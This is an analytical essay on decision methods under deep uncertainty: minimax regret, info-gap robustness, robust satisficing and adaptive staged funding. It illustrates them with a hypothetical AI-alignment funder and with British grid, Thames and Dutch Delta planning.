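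They suggest two remedies. The first is to rank some probabilities without giving them numbers, for example by requiring that each extreme scenario be no more likely than the central scenario it departs from. If the foundation's advisers agreed only that a race was no more likely than working tests, they would give a race at most half the weight. A's average regret would then be at most 3.5, since its regret is 7 in a race and zero when tests work.

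The second remedy is to compare each option with the median payoff in each future rather than the best, so that one extraordinary proposal can't move the benchmark far. Manipulation is still possible, because adding E to the original three projects would make the foundation switch from A to C.

### What British planners do now

National Grid's successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has also used the rule to decide when to build power lines. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) gives an example with two projects, each of which can go ahead at the earliest possible date or somewhat later. The largest regret is £153 million if both go ahead at the earliest date, £102 million or £51 million if only one does, depending on which, and £15 million if both are delayed. Under the rule, both should therefore be delayed.

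An earlier report from NESO's predecessor acknowledged a concern of Ofgem, the energy regulator, that one scenario, Gone Green, could justify lines that were built too early or barely used. NESO therefore investigates any of the rule's recommendations that depend on a single scenario, and tests whether the answer changes when some scenarios get more weight than others. The unweighted rule does not treat all scenarios as equally likely, although NESO describes it that way. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which minimax regret selects an option that no set of probabilities, equal or unequal, would favor.

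NESO also commissioned a review of the rule. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, judged it "sub-optimal" for major grid investments. They tested it on 32 combinations of five grid projects in four scenarios. Least worst regret selected the package of all five. When they raised the cost of that package by £10 million (0.04 percent) in one scenario, the rule left out one of the projects.

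They instead recommend robust Bayesian analysis, which means calculating the expected cost of every option under a wide range of probabilities and looking for one that is always best or nearly best. In the original data, building all five projects was cheapest for 99.4 percent of the probability combinations. After the £10 million change, the smaller package was cheapest for 57 percent of the combinations.

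The tiny change also altered the most frequent winner under the recommended Bayesian method, so it is weaker evidence against least worst regret than it first appears. The advantage of the Bayesian method is that planners could see the decision had become close, whereas least worst regret only gave them a different winner. The Bayesian percentages depend on how the analysts sampled the probabilities, so they aren't the chance that a package is best. The review also isn't fully independent of the earlier criticism, because Zachary worked on both.

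The rule will be used for one more grid plan, due in June 2026, for which Ofgem's *Approval of the Second Transitional Centralised Strategic Network Plan (tCSNP2) Refresh Methodology* (2026) accepted the 2025 method. For the successor, due by December 2028, NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) selects the electricity network by cost-benefit analysis of a single energy pathway, followed by sensitivity and stress tests. This is closer to predict-then-act, but the pathway is partly a forecast and partly a government decision about where to put power plants. A foundation can't decide whether AI developers will race, so it has less reason to plan around one future.

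Capacity auctions still use least worst regret, but planners now handle more of the uncertainty with statistical simulations and put fewer separate scenarios into the regret table. To keep supplies as reliable as before, NESO began adding a margin to the result, which the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported. In 2026 the margin was 0.4 gigawatts, part of a 5-gigawatt target for an auction covering the winter of 2027–28, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). The experts accepted the margin as a stopgap but asked for a more formal way to decide how much risk to take.

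The need for a margin suggests that the old list of scenarios had determined the level of caution without anyone saying so. A foundation could avoid this by first agreeing on its limits, such as the no-harm condition, and then using regret to choose among the portfolios that satisfy them.

### When applicants choose what to propose

So far the foundation has known all its options. In practice, a research team knows of several projects it could do and submits the one it likes best, which may not be the one that would help the foundation most. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, work out which approval rule minimizes a funder's largest regret here. Regret is the value to the funder of the best project the team could have done, minus the value the funder can expect under its rule.

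If the team may submit only one project, the best rule has two tiers. The funder always approves a project that is valuable enough to the funder. It approves a less valuable project with a probability that falls as the team's own gain from the project rises.

Suppose a team could build a prestigious model-training tool, worth 10 to the team and 2 to the foundation, or test existing audits, worth 5 to the team and 6 to the foundation. If the foundation approves anything with a positive value, the team proposes the tool, and the foundation's regret is 6 − 2 = 4. Now suppose the foundation always approves the test but approves the tool only 40 percent of the time. Proposing the tool is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the team, less than the 5 it gets from the test, so the team proposes the test and the foundation has no regret.

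When the tool is the team's only project, the rule gives the foundation an average of 0.8 instead of 2, for a regret of 1.2. The foundation must sometimes reject a project it would rather fund, because teams would otherwise have no reason to offer anything better. It would have to announce the lottery beforehand and stick to the result, which its staff might find hard to defend to a disappointed applicant.

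Funders can do better by letting teams submit more than one project. A team can then propose both its own favorite and the project the funder would prefer, which gives the funder a better fallback than rejection. To keep the team from hiding the second project, the funder must make submitting both worth at least as much to the team as submitting either alone. Guo and Shmaya show that allowing two proposals per team keeps the largest regret as low as allowing an unlimited number.

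The model assumes that no project has a negative value to the funder, an assumption that fails for alignment grants. The rule could give a harmful project a 40 percent chance of approval, so the foundation would have to screen proposals for harm before applying it. But the foundation could use paired proposals right away. For example, it could ask the disputed interpretability team for one plan to publish everything and another to share sensitive findings only with safety researchers, then compare how much each would help competitors.

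## Info-gap robustness: how wrong the estimates may be

Regret analysis depends on which futures a foundation lists, and the foundation may not trust itself to write a good list. It may have only a rough estimate of how much a project would help competitors, and no idea how far off that estimate could be. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineering professor at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for this kind of problem. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. The foundation can use the method to work out how wrong an estimate could be before a project fell short of a result it requires.

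### From an estimate to a robustness figure

This example leaves out the table of futures and assumes the foundation is sure how much good two projects would do but unsure how much spillover harm they would cause. The training method (A) has a benefit of 12 units and an estimated spillover harm of 6, so its best-guess net payoff is 6. Theory (C) has a benefit of 2 and an estimated harm of 0.5, so its best-guess net payoff is 1.5.

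Ben-Haim explains the method in a chapter of the book by Marchau and colleagues. For these projects it works like this:

1. Write down how a choice leads to a result. Here, the payoff is the benefit minus the spillover harm.
2. Set a required result, the worst outcome the funder would accept. Suppose the foundation requires no net harm, or a payoff of at least zero.
3. Check that each project meets the requirement if the estimates are right, and reject any that doesn't.
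4. Draw a range around the estimate and keep widening it. If the error is at most 50 percent, A's harm is between 3 and 9 units. If it is at most 100 percent, the harm is between 0 and 12. There is no final, widest range, because nobody knows how large the error could be.
5. Find the widest range in which even the worst case meets the requirement. The width of that range is the project's robustness.

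If α is the largest error the range allows, as a share of the estimate, then

robustness = the largest α for which the worst payoff in the range ≥ the required result

The worst payoff is the benefit − estimated harm × (1 + α), so in this example

robustness = (benefit − required result) / estimated harm − 1

For A this gives 12/6 − 1 = 1, an error of 100 percent, so the project's spillover could be twice the estimate before it did net harm. For C it gives 2/0.5 − 1 = 3, an error of 300 percent. Ben-Haim's rule is to choose the more robust option, which is C. He calls this robust satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough result instead of seeking the best one.

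The uncertain quantity can also be a probability. If an adviser puts the disputed interpretability project's chance of harm at 20 percent, the true chance could be higher by a quarter of that estimate before reaching the 25 percent dividing line found earlier.

Ben-Haim pairs robustness with a measure of possible good luck:

opportuneness = the smallest α for which the best payoff in the range ≥ a hoped-for result

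For A to reach a payoff of 9, its spillover harm would have to be 3, which is 50 percent below the estimate. A smaller percentage is better here, because reaching the payoff then takes less luck. C can't reach 9, because its payoff is at most 2 even with no spillover. Ben-Haim expects most designers to put robustness first and use opportuneness to break ties.

### How the required result changes the ranking

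C is the more robust choice only if the foundation asks for little:

| Required payoff | Error A tolerates | Error C tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 300% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 200% |
| 1.09 | 82% | 82% |
| 1.25 | 79% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | Can't meet it |
| 6 | 0% | Can't meet it |

The ranking flips at a required payoff of 12/11, or about 1.09. A foundation has to specify the payoff it requires more precisely than "some good", because requiring 1 unit favors C and requiring 1.25 favors A.

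Ben-Haim finds the same reversal in a choice between two designs for an electric switch. Under a given force, the new design and the established one are expected to move 6 and 3 units respectively, but engineers know less about the new design's stiffness. The established design is more robust if the minimum required movement is below 2.4 units, and the new one is more robust if it is above that.

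Each project's robustness is zero when the requirement equals its best-guess payoff, since any unfavorable error would then make it fall short. Ben-Haim concludes that people facing deep uncertainty shouldn't rank options by their predicted results. This goes too far, because errors can also favor a project, but it is a useful warning against promising a board of trustees the predicted result.

In this form of the method, no mix of A and C is more robust than the more robust of the two alone, whatever the requirement, because the worst case always has both estimates wrong by the full amount. For example, an even split has a benefit of 7 and an estimated harm of 3.25, so it tolerates an error of 115 percent, less than C alone. Analysts can instead use a rounded range that excludes cases where both errors are at their largest. Giving A about 3 percent of the budget would then be the most robust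 way to avoid net harm, but it would raise the tolerance only from 300 percent to 316 percent.

### What happens when the estimate moves

If the staff double their estimate of A's spillover harm from 6 units to 12, A's robustness falls from 100 percent to zero. It falls only because the staff now measure errors from 12 units instead of 6. The project is the same, and it still does net harm only if its spillover exceeds 12 units.

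The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued in writing since 2006 that this is a fatal weakness (Sniedovich, 2022). In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012), he called the approach "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor, the range of possible values is vast and nobody can say which values are more likely, which are the conditions for which Ben-Haim recommends it. If the true value is no more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else, a funder has no reason to start the analysis there.

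The method also ignores what happens when the estimate is off by more than the smallest error that would lead to harm. Suppose the foundation is comparing two audits, and its best guess is that either would miss 20 percent of unsafe systems. The first does harm only if it misses between 25 and 35 percent, because at lower rates it is reliable enough, and at higher rates developers notice the failures and stop trusting it. The second does harm if it misses less than 10 percent, because developers would then be tempted to pursue much riskier systems, or more than 30 percent, because it would then pass too many unsafe ones.

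| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates at which it is acceptable | All except 25–35% | Only 10–30% |
| Share of all possible miss rates | 90% | 20% |
| Error before the first failure | 5 points | 10 points |

Info-gap ranks the second audit higher, although that audit does harm over most of the range. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a series of critical reviews, Sniedovich (2011) calls the region that the method leaves unexamined "No Man's Land". He argues that the method is a "radius of stability", a measure that dates from about 1960 and suits small disturbances around a trusted value. He also proves that info-gap is a special case of maximin.

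The ranking also depends on whether the analyst measures error in percentages or in units. C tolerates three times as much percentage error as A. But A can absorb 6 more units of harm than expected and C only 1.5, so A is more robust in units at every requirement that either project can meet. A policy brief from the London School of Economics, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), calls the choice of measure "ad-hoc". The foundation would need a reason for using percentages, such as a record showing that large estimates tend to be wrong by more units than small ones.

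### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, denies that the analysis is local. He argues that the ranges usually expand without limit and that the method measures how wrong the best guess can be, rather than assuming it is right.

This is a good answer for projects whose results only get worse as the estimate gets worse. More spillover always makes A less valuable, so once A has failed at 12 units, there is no need to check 20 or 50. But it doesn't answer the audit example. The calculation stops at the first failure, so the second audit wins however far the ranges could have expanded. The result also still depends on the best guess, and Ben-Haim accepts that changing that guess will usually change the decision.

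Ben-Haim also denies that his method is just maximin, because maximin requires a funder to say how large the error could be. Suppose the foundation believes that neither spillover estimate is off by more than 50 percent. A's worst payoff is then 3 and C's is 1.25, so a funder using maximin would choose A, while one using info-gap with a no-harm requirement would still choose C. Ben-Haim concedes that an economist could always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming that the funder had some other limit in mind. Sniedovich's proof changes the score that maximin uses, giving an option α if it meets the requirement throughout the range and minus infinity if it doesn't. Maximin then selects the same option as info-gap. Both are right, and a funder has little need to settle what the method should be called.

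If no error in the same example exceeds 50 percent, A's payoff is at least 3 and C's is at most 1.75, so A is better in every possible case. A funder who followed the robustness ranking would still pick C, for protection against errors that can't happen. Ben-Haim could answer that a funder who knows the limit doesn't need info-gap, or should raise the requirement. Either way, the funder needs some idea of how large the errors are likely to be.

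Ben-Haim's most promising reply is that robustness can stand in for the probability of success. He cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions any change that increases robustness also makes an acceptable result more likely. In the foundation's case, the condition would be that both spillover estimates are equally reliable, meaning that each has the same chance of being wrong by any given multiple. A fails if its true harm is more than twice the estimate, and C fails if its true harm is more than four times the estimate, so under that condition C can't be more likely to fail than A.

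But suppose A's estimate comes from a careful study, with a 5 percent chance of being too low by more than half, while C's is a guess with a 20 percent chance of being too low by more than three-quarters. C is then four times as likely to do net harm, despite its higher robustness. An analyst can correct for this by measuring errors in C's estimate in steps four times as large, which lowers C's robustness to 75 percent and puts A ahead. But the analyst has to judge how likely large errors are in order to choose the size of the steps.

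Some users of info-gap have openly made judgments about likelihood. According to Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Hall and Harvey's 2009 work on flooding assumed that values become less likely the farther they are from the estimate. That assumption would justify starting from the estimate, but info-gap is supposed to work without claims about likelihood.

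### When the advisers disagree about the sign

Suppose one adviser estimates A's spillover harm at 6 units and the other at 15. They also disagree about C, but less sharply:

| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimated harm | 6 | 15 |
| A's best-guess payoff | 6 | −3 |
| Error A tolerates | 100% | Rejected at the start |
| C's estimated harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| C's best-guess payoff | 1.5 | 1 |
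| Error C tolerates | 300% | 100% |

The foundation can't use info-gap to decide whether to fund A, because the method takes a best guess as given and the advisers disagree about it. Averaging their estimates gives 10.5 units and a tolerance of 14 percent, which describes neither adviser's view. Ben-Haim's replies don't help much here, because asking how wrong the best guess can be is useful when people share a best guess that does some good, and these advisers disagree even about its sign.

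The calculation is still useful for C, which passes from both starting points. The foundation could adopt a rule of funding only projects that have some minimum robustness under every adviser's estimate. The opportuneness formula also shows that A would break even if its harm were 12 units, 20 percent below the second adviser's estimate. Both advisers can agree on the figure of 12 because it is calculated from the benefit and the requirement, without using anyone's estimate of spillover.

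Even the break-even figure assumes that the benefit is certain. If the benefit and the harm could both be wrong by the same percentage, then by the first adviser's figures A could do net harm if the error exceeds 33 percent, and C if it exceeds 60 percent. A foundation that tests only the spillover estimate could badly overrate both projects.

### Tests against other methods

Two studies have applied info-gap and a rival method to the same problem. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap with Robust Decision Making for choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. In their model, the climate could change abruptly if it crossed a threshold. Policymakers did not know where the threshold was but could learn about it over time. According to Sniedovich's review of an earlier draft, the researchers tested four strategies under 2,662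 combinations of assumptions, using a modified version of DICE, a model of the economy and climate.

The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. They differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses. Info-gap, for example, measures protection against bad surprises separately from the chance of good ones. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both leave the final trade-off to the decision-maker. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim's books plainly do rank options by robustness. He also pointed out that with so few combinations, the researchers could have checked every strategy in all of them instead of working outward from an estimate.

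Lempert helped create Robust Decision Making, and Hall had written about info-gap with Ben-Haim, so the team included an experienced user of each method. The methods' agreement on one climate problem is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that either recommendation was right, or that the methods would agree when the starting estimate might have the wrong sign.

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) tested Sniedovich's objection more directly in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*. They planned 50 years of water supply for part of Sussex, in southern England, using 288 futures that combined 72 scenarios for river flow with 4 for demand. A plan succeeded in a future if the risk of a shortage was no higher than in the previous 50 years.

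For info-gap, which measures local robustness, the team ranked the scenarios by severity and started in the middle. They then moved outward from each future in which a plan succeeded to its neighbors, and stopped wherever the plan failed. They did this for 28,000 randomly assembled plans. For robust optimization, which measures global robustness, they used an algorithm to improve plans over 500 generations and scored each plan by the share of all 288 futures in which it succeeded.

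Info-gap's best plans cost more than robust optimization's at every level of robustness. The cheapest one that did better than doing nothing cost over £60 million and scored only 2 percent. Roach and colleagues attribute the extra cost partly to a "blocking" effect. Suppose one future has a moderate drought early on, and the next has a worse one decades later. A plan that builds its reservoirs late fails in the first future, so surviving the second doesn't count toward its info-gap robustness. As a result, the info-gap plans often started with a large reservoir. The robust optimization plans tended to start with a cheaper scheme for reusing wastewater and add other sources later.

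The team's tests of different starting points gave Ben-Haim's side some support. The best plans hardly changed when the team started from a milder or harsher future, except among plans with less than 50 percent robustness. A highly robust plan succeeds across a range of futures wide enough to include all three starting points. But the team expected the starting point to matter more as the range of uncertainty grows, and in alignment funding, advisers can start from estimates with opposite signs.

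The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between local and global robustness, because the two methods also searched for plans differently. The algorithm found several plans that weren't among the 28,000, though the team thought this mattered less than they had expected. They also had to devise a version of info-gap that counts futures, because 50-year records of river flow can't easily be ranked from mild to severe. The figures here are from the study's manuscript, and the journal published an erratum in 2017.

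Other water studies suggest that the choice of robustness method often matters. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) compared several methods, including info-gap, on urban water supply in North Carolina's Research Triangle. Roach and colleagues report that the measures ranked the solutions differently. They also cite a 2013 comparison by Matrosov and colleagues in which info-gap and Robust Decision Making led to different plans. A foundation that calls a portfolio "robust" should therefore name the measure it used.

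### Whether "good enough" is a rule in its own right

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is an independent principle of rational choice or just a form of expected value maximization. They discuss robust satisficing as part of Robust Decision Making and set info-gap aside, but much of their argument applies to both.

Robust satisficing is appealing because a choice that looks best under one set of probabilities can be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Always preparing for the worst set makes the decision depend only on the most pessimistic view. Robust satisficing favors options that do well under most of the plausible probabilities, so moderate views also influence the decision.

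The word "most" is a problem because counting probabilities, like counting futures, requires weighting them. If the weights are the chances that each probability is correct, the probabilities combine into a single one, which the foundation is then back to using.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, such as 15 to 35 percent, with no single figure being a candidate for the correct one. The weights would then measure how much of the range favors an option, not the chance that some figure is true. But they note that advocates of robust methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when an analyst counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

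Info-gap measures distance from an estimate, so it counts neither. That avoids the problem with "most" but gives the funder no reason to value distance. Tolerating a 300 percent error is better than tolerating a 100 percent error only if errors between those sizes might occur. To believe that they might, the funder needs some view of what is likely, though not a full set of probabilities.

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, robust satisficing can lead to a different choice than maximizing expected value. Suppose A's spillover harm has a 90 percent chance of being 6 units and a 10 percent chance of being 20, while C's is certain to be 0.5. A's expected payoff is (0.9 × 6) − (0.1 × 8) = 4.6, compared with 1.5 for C, so a funder maximizing expected value chooses A. A funder who most wants to avoid net harm chooses C, because A has a 10 percent chance of causing net harm and C has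 none.

The second funder's choice also maximizes expected value if every acceptable result scores 1 and every unacceptable one scores 0. Mogensen and Thorstad note that operations researchers noticed a similar equivalence in 1972. But the rule matches expected value only on this odd scale, where a net harm of 0.1 units is as bad as one of 50. As with scenario discovery, the remedy is to try several thresholds.

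Mogensen and Thorstad also defend choosing a project that is good enough over seeking the best one, by comparing the choice to an election in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose 60 of 100 voters think A is the best project and 40 think C is. The team behind A then splits its proposal into two versions, one that publishes everything and one that delays sensitive details, and each is the favorite of 30 voters. C now wins with 40 votes, although most voters still prefer either version of A to C. If voters instead approve every project that meets a fixed standard, splitting the proposal doesn't reduce A's support.

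This works only if the standard stays fixed. Robust Decision Making often defines "good enough" as having low regret, so a new proposal can change which of the old ones qualify. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, particularly for catastrophes. An uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case everyone's regret would be zero. Info-gap's required result is an absolute threshold, so a hopeless new proposal can't change the order of A and C, although it could under minimax regret.

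The comparison with elections doesn't prove that robust satisficing is the right rule, since other voting systems might work even better. We also can't soon judge the rule by its results, because the methods are recent and the policies they are meant for play out over decades. For now, we have to judge it mainly by whether its reasoning is persuasive.

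## Funding in stages, with triggers for stopping

The methods so far help the foundation choose a portfolio once. The foundation could instead spend a little, see what happens, and then decide what to do with the rest. An adaptive plan states what to do now, which indicators to watch, and how the plan will change if an indicator reaches a certain value, called a trigger. Planners agree on the trigger before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result.

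### What a pilot is worth

In the three-project example, let the three futures have equal weight. Giving the whole $10 million to the training method (A) is then worth

(12 − 3 + 0) / 3 = 3 units

The auditing tool (B) is worth 1 unit and theory (C) about 1.3, so A is the best single choice. Now suppose the foundation spends only a tenth of the budget on a pilot of A, learns from it which future holds, and gives the other $9 million to the project that does best in that future:

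| Future | Pilot of A | Remaining nine-tenths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests work, mild competition | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | A: 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Race | 0.1 × −3 = −0.3 | B: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Hidden faults | 0 | C: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The average is 17.1 / 3 = 5.7 units, nearly twice the value of funding A outright. A foundation that knew the future from the start would average 6, so having to find out lowers the average by only 0.3 units.

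The averages weight the three futures equally, but the staged plan does as well as A when tests work and better in the other two futures, so advisers who disagree about the odds can still agree that starting with the pilot beats funding A outright. The staged plan's largest regret is 0.7, compared with 3.96 for the best fixed mix.

This assumes that a tenth of the money does a tenth of the harm. If competitors can copy the method from the pilot, all of A's harm in a race may occur at that stage. The total in a race is then −3 + 3.6 = 0.6, and the value of the plan falls to (12 + 0.6 + 1.8) / 3 = 4.8. Shrinking the pilot to 1 percent of the budget would raise the value only to 4.98, even if the pilot revealed just as much. Keeping the results private would help more, since it could recover up to 0.9 units.

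The signal also has to arrive while there is money left to redirect. If a share s of the budget has gone to A by then, and harm grows with spending,

value of the plan = 6 − 3s

If the signal comes after the foundation has spent half the money, the plan is worth 4.5. If it comes after the foundation has spent everything, the plan is worth 3, the same as funding A outright. The foundation will know more when it plans its next budget, but it will be too late to change how this one is spent.

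### Mapping the pathways

Most plans involve more than one such decision. Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers developed a method for these cases called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. In Marchau and colleagues' book, they demonstrate it on the Waas, an invented river where low water stops cargo ships for an average of 29 days a year. The method has seven steps:

1. Set a target and list the uncertainties. On the Waas, low water should stop ships for less than 2 percent of the year, or about 7 days. The planners simulate 30 futures with different climates and weather.
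2. Find out when the present policy will miss the target. This is its tipping point. On the Waas, it comes almost at once.
3. Find the tipping point of every alternative.
4. Map which actions can follow which, and compare the costs and side effects of each route.
5. Choose a first action, the triggers for later ones, and whatever the planners must do now to keep those later actions possible.
6. Carry out the first action.
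7. Watch the indicators, and switch when one reaches its trigger.

The simulation starts in 2000 and gives these results:

| Action | Cost | Typical tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | €40 million | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2082 in the driest climate, otherwise after 2100 |
| Large-scale dredging | €180,000–220,000 a year | After 2100 |
| Small ships | €40 million | After 2100 |

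The planners prefer to start with small-scale dredging because it is cheap, it probably works for decades, and they can still move to any of the other actions later. Buying small ships immediately would meet the target for the whole century, but the planners would have spent €40 million on a fleet they might never need and would be reluctant to abandon.

A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to prepare. If an indicator is rising steadily,

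trigger = tipping point − (rise per year × years needed to act)

A good indicator must also be reliable, with few false alarms or missed signals. The obvious indicator is often a poor one. For example, Dutch planners care about peak flows on the Rhine, but these vary so much that it could take 30 to 40 years to distinguish the effect of climate change from chance. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested watching summer flows instead, which may show a change sooner.

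### A staged grant for the training method

The first stage for project A could be a one-year grant of $1 million. The team would give its results to three outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement before publishing anything. The reviewers could approve full publication, restrict the details to safety researchers, or withhold them.

The foundation also needs a measure of spillover that works before competitors have seen the method. It could pay an independent engineer to train a small model with and without the method, and compare the computing power needed to reach the same score on general tests. Suppose that, according to the foundation's model, A does net harm if it saves more than 30 percent of that computing power. If each new version of the method saves another 5 percentage points every three months, and a review takes six months, the trigger should be 30 − (5 × 2) = 20 percent.

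The reviewers who decide whether to stop a project should not include the research team or the staff member who recommended the grant. The foundation should hold back the second payment until a majority of the reviewers approve it, so that funding stops automatically if the report is late or incomplete. If reviewers make random errors like those of the funders in the earlier voting example, a single reviewer would continue a project worth −1 in 16 percent of cases and stop one worth +1 equally often. A majority of three would make each mistake in 7 percent of cases.

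The other teams also have to be available when the foundation wants to switch. Theorists who get no money during the pilot may take other jobs. Even if small holding grants to B's and C's teams used another tenth of the budget and did no good in themselves, the staged plan would still be worth 5.1 units.

Each project can create its own kind of lock-in. The foundation can move funding from A to B or C at any time, but it can't withdraw A's method once the team has published it. After publication, a trigger can only stop further improvements. B creates lock-in if developers rely on the audit and drop other precautions, because ending the grant doesn't bring those precautions back.

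### Late signals, good news and the cost of waiting

Haasnoot and colleagues recommend pathways when people can act faster than conditions change and can detect the trend. A foundation easily meets the first condition, since withholding a payment is much quicker than building a dike. The second is harder to meet. A funder who judged OpenAI's work on human feedback only by its commercial use would have seen little until ChatGPT, by which time it was far too late to stop. Frequent reviews don't help if the indicator changes only after the harm, so the private training test is a better indicator than a count of products.

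A pilot can also point to the wrong future. A trial of A can show whether the method saves computing power but not whether companies will race to use it, so the foundation would need other evidence for that. Suppose the combined evidence correctly identifies the future with probability r, and otherwise is equally likely to point to either of the wrong ones. A foundation that always follows the evidence can expect 5.7 × r units, which is better than funding A outright only if r is above 53 percent.

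Errors may not be random, because the team running the pilot wants the second payment. If the team can make a race look like the future where tests work, the foundation will put the rest of its money into A and lose 3 units in a race. The average falls to (12 − 3 + 1.8) / 3 = 3.6. If the team can also disguise hidden faults, the average is 3, and the pilot has achieved nothing. An independent test makes this harder. Promising to pay the staff for a few months after a stop, and to count private results in their favor when they next apply, would also help.

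Delay is the other cost. If waiting for the pilot reduces what the remaining $9 million can achieve by a share d, the plan is worth

0.3 + 5.4 × (1 − d)

This drops below 3 when d is more than 50 percent, or more than 33 percent if all of A's harm in a race occurs at the pilot stage. A foundation that expects only two useful years before advanced AI arrives could lose half that time to a one-year pilot, so it should run a shorter one or none. It could also start funding theory during the pilot, since C does no harm in any of the three futures, but it would then have less money left for A if tests work.

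### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used triggers of this kind for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier closes to keep storm tides out of the city, and walls and embankments protect the land on either side of it. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the rest of the century. Every five years the agency checks indicators such as sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of barrier closures, and every ten years it updates the whole plan.

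The Thames Barrier is limited to an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The Environment Agency has to raise the walls upstream before the average reaches 50, so that the barrier can stay open on more tides. The agency's ten-year monitoring report, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found no statistically significant increase in closures. Only three years had more than 10, but 2013–14 had 50. If the agency had set its trigger at 50 closures in any single year, it could have started the work decades early because of one exceptional year.

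Two of the plan's main dates moved anyway, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| Step | Date in 2012 | Date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

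The monitoring report had forecast the earlier date for the upstream walls, because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides. The sea had also been rising faster, by 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. By contrast, the agency brought forward the choice of barrier to allow enough time for planning and approval. It had favored two options, but a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency is keeping them all open until the decision.

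The agency did not wait for closures to reach the limit in either case. A foundation should likewise be willing to hold a review earlier than planned when forecasts change or when it finds that stopping takes longer than it thought. But staff who can move a review earlier can also postpone it, so the foundation should require written reasons and the reviewers' consent for any delay.

The Thames plan has so far shown that an agency can revise its schedule in an orderly way. The largest works are still to come and may depend on money that nobody has yet promised. In *TE2100 Advisory Group*, a letter to the environment secretary about the updated plan, the Thames Estuary 2100 Advisory Group asked for long-term funding and for the plan to have legal force in planning decisions.

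### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands gave its adaptive plan stronger legal and financial support. The Delta Programme, which began in 2010, covers flood protection, fresh water and adapting towns and countryside to extreme weather. It has its own law, a fund of about €1 billion a year and a commissioner who works at some distance from daily politics. Marchau and colleagues report that this legal basis helped the programme survive a short-lived government's attempt to dismantle it.

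Some of its triggers are scheduled. The government reviews the main strategies every six years and the flood standards every twelve. Since 2017 a panel of experts, the Signal Group, has also looked for unexpected developments between reviews. A development justifies reconsidering a strategy only if researchers have measured it, can explain it physically, and expect it to have an effect soon. In its first year the group discussed 20 developments and found that two met these criteria: faster deterioration of the Antarctic ice and more frequent and intense cloudbursts. A foundation could use a similar filter to avoid revising its portfolio after every striking AI announcement.

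Other thresholds are in meters of sea level rise. *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, explains that researchers chose fixed levels because climate scenarios change regularly. For example, pumps will have to replace natural drainage at the port of IJmuiden once the sea has risen about 0.4 meters. A new scenario changes the expected date but not the threshold. The foundation's 20 percent limit on saved computing power has the same advantage over a promise to reconsider in 2028.

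Monitoring only the sea level would be a mistake, though. The ministry expects to replace two storm barriers, the Maeslant and the Eastern Scheldt, between 2070 and 2100 because they will be worn out, not because the sea will have risen too far. A grant can likewise end for an ordinary reason, such as the lead researcher leaving, even when every risk indicator looks fine.

The planners had less success with fresh water. They paused their work on tipping points because the policy goals were too vague for them to tell when a measure would have failed. "Reducing catastrophic risk" is at least as vague, so the foundation can't set a trigger until it defines that goal in measurable terms.

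Carrying out the plan has been harder still. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the program's first phase (2015 to 2021) were late. Measures for the main water system were three years late on average, and late measures almost always went over budget.

In September 2026 the second six-yearly review concluded that continuing on the present course was "not an option". *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, says the review sorted existing choices into those to keep, improve or change, and those for which alternatives should be prepared. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), Commissioner Co Verdaas wants the country to raise water spending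 from about 1 percent of national income to at least 2 percent, an increase of more than €11 billion a year.

The review triggered advice, but the government still has to find the money. A funder that wants to stop a project has an easier task, provided it hasn't yet paid for the next stage.

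## How the methods have performed in water and climate planning

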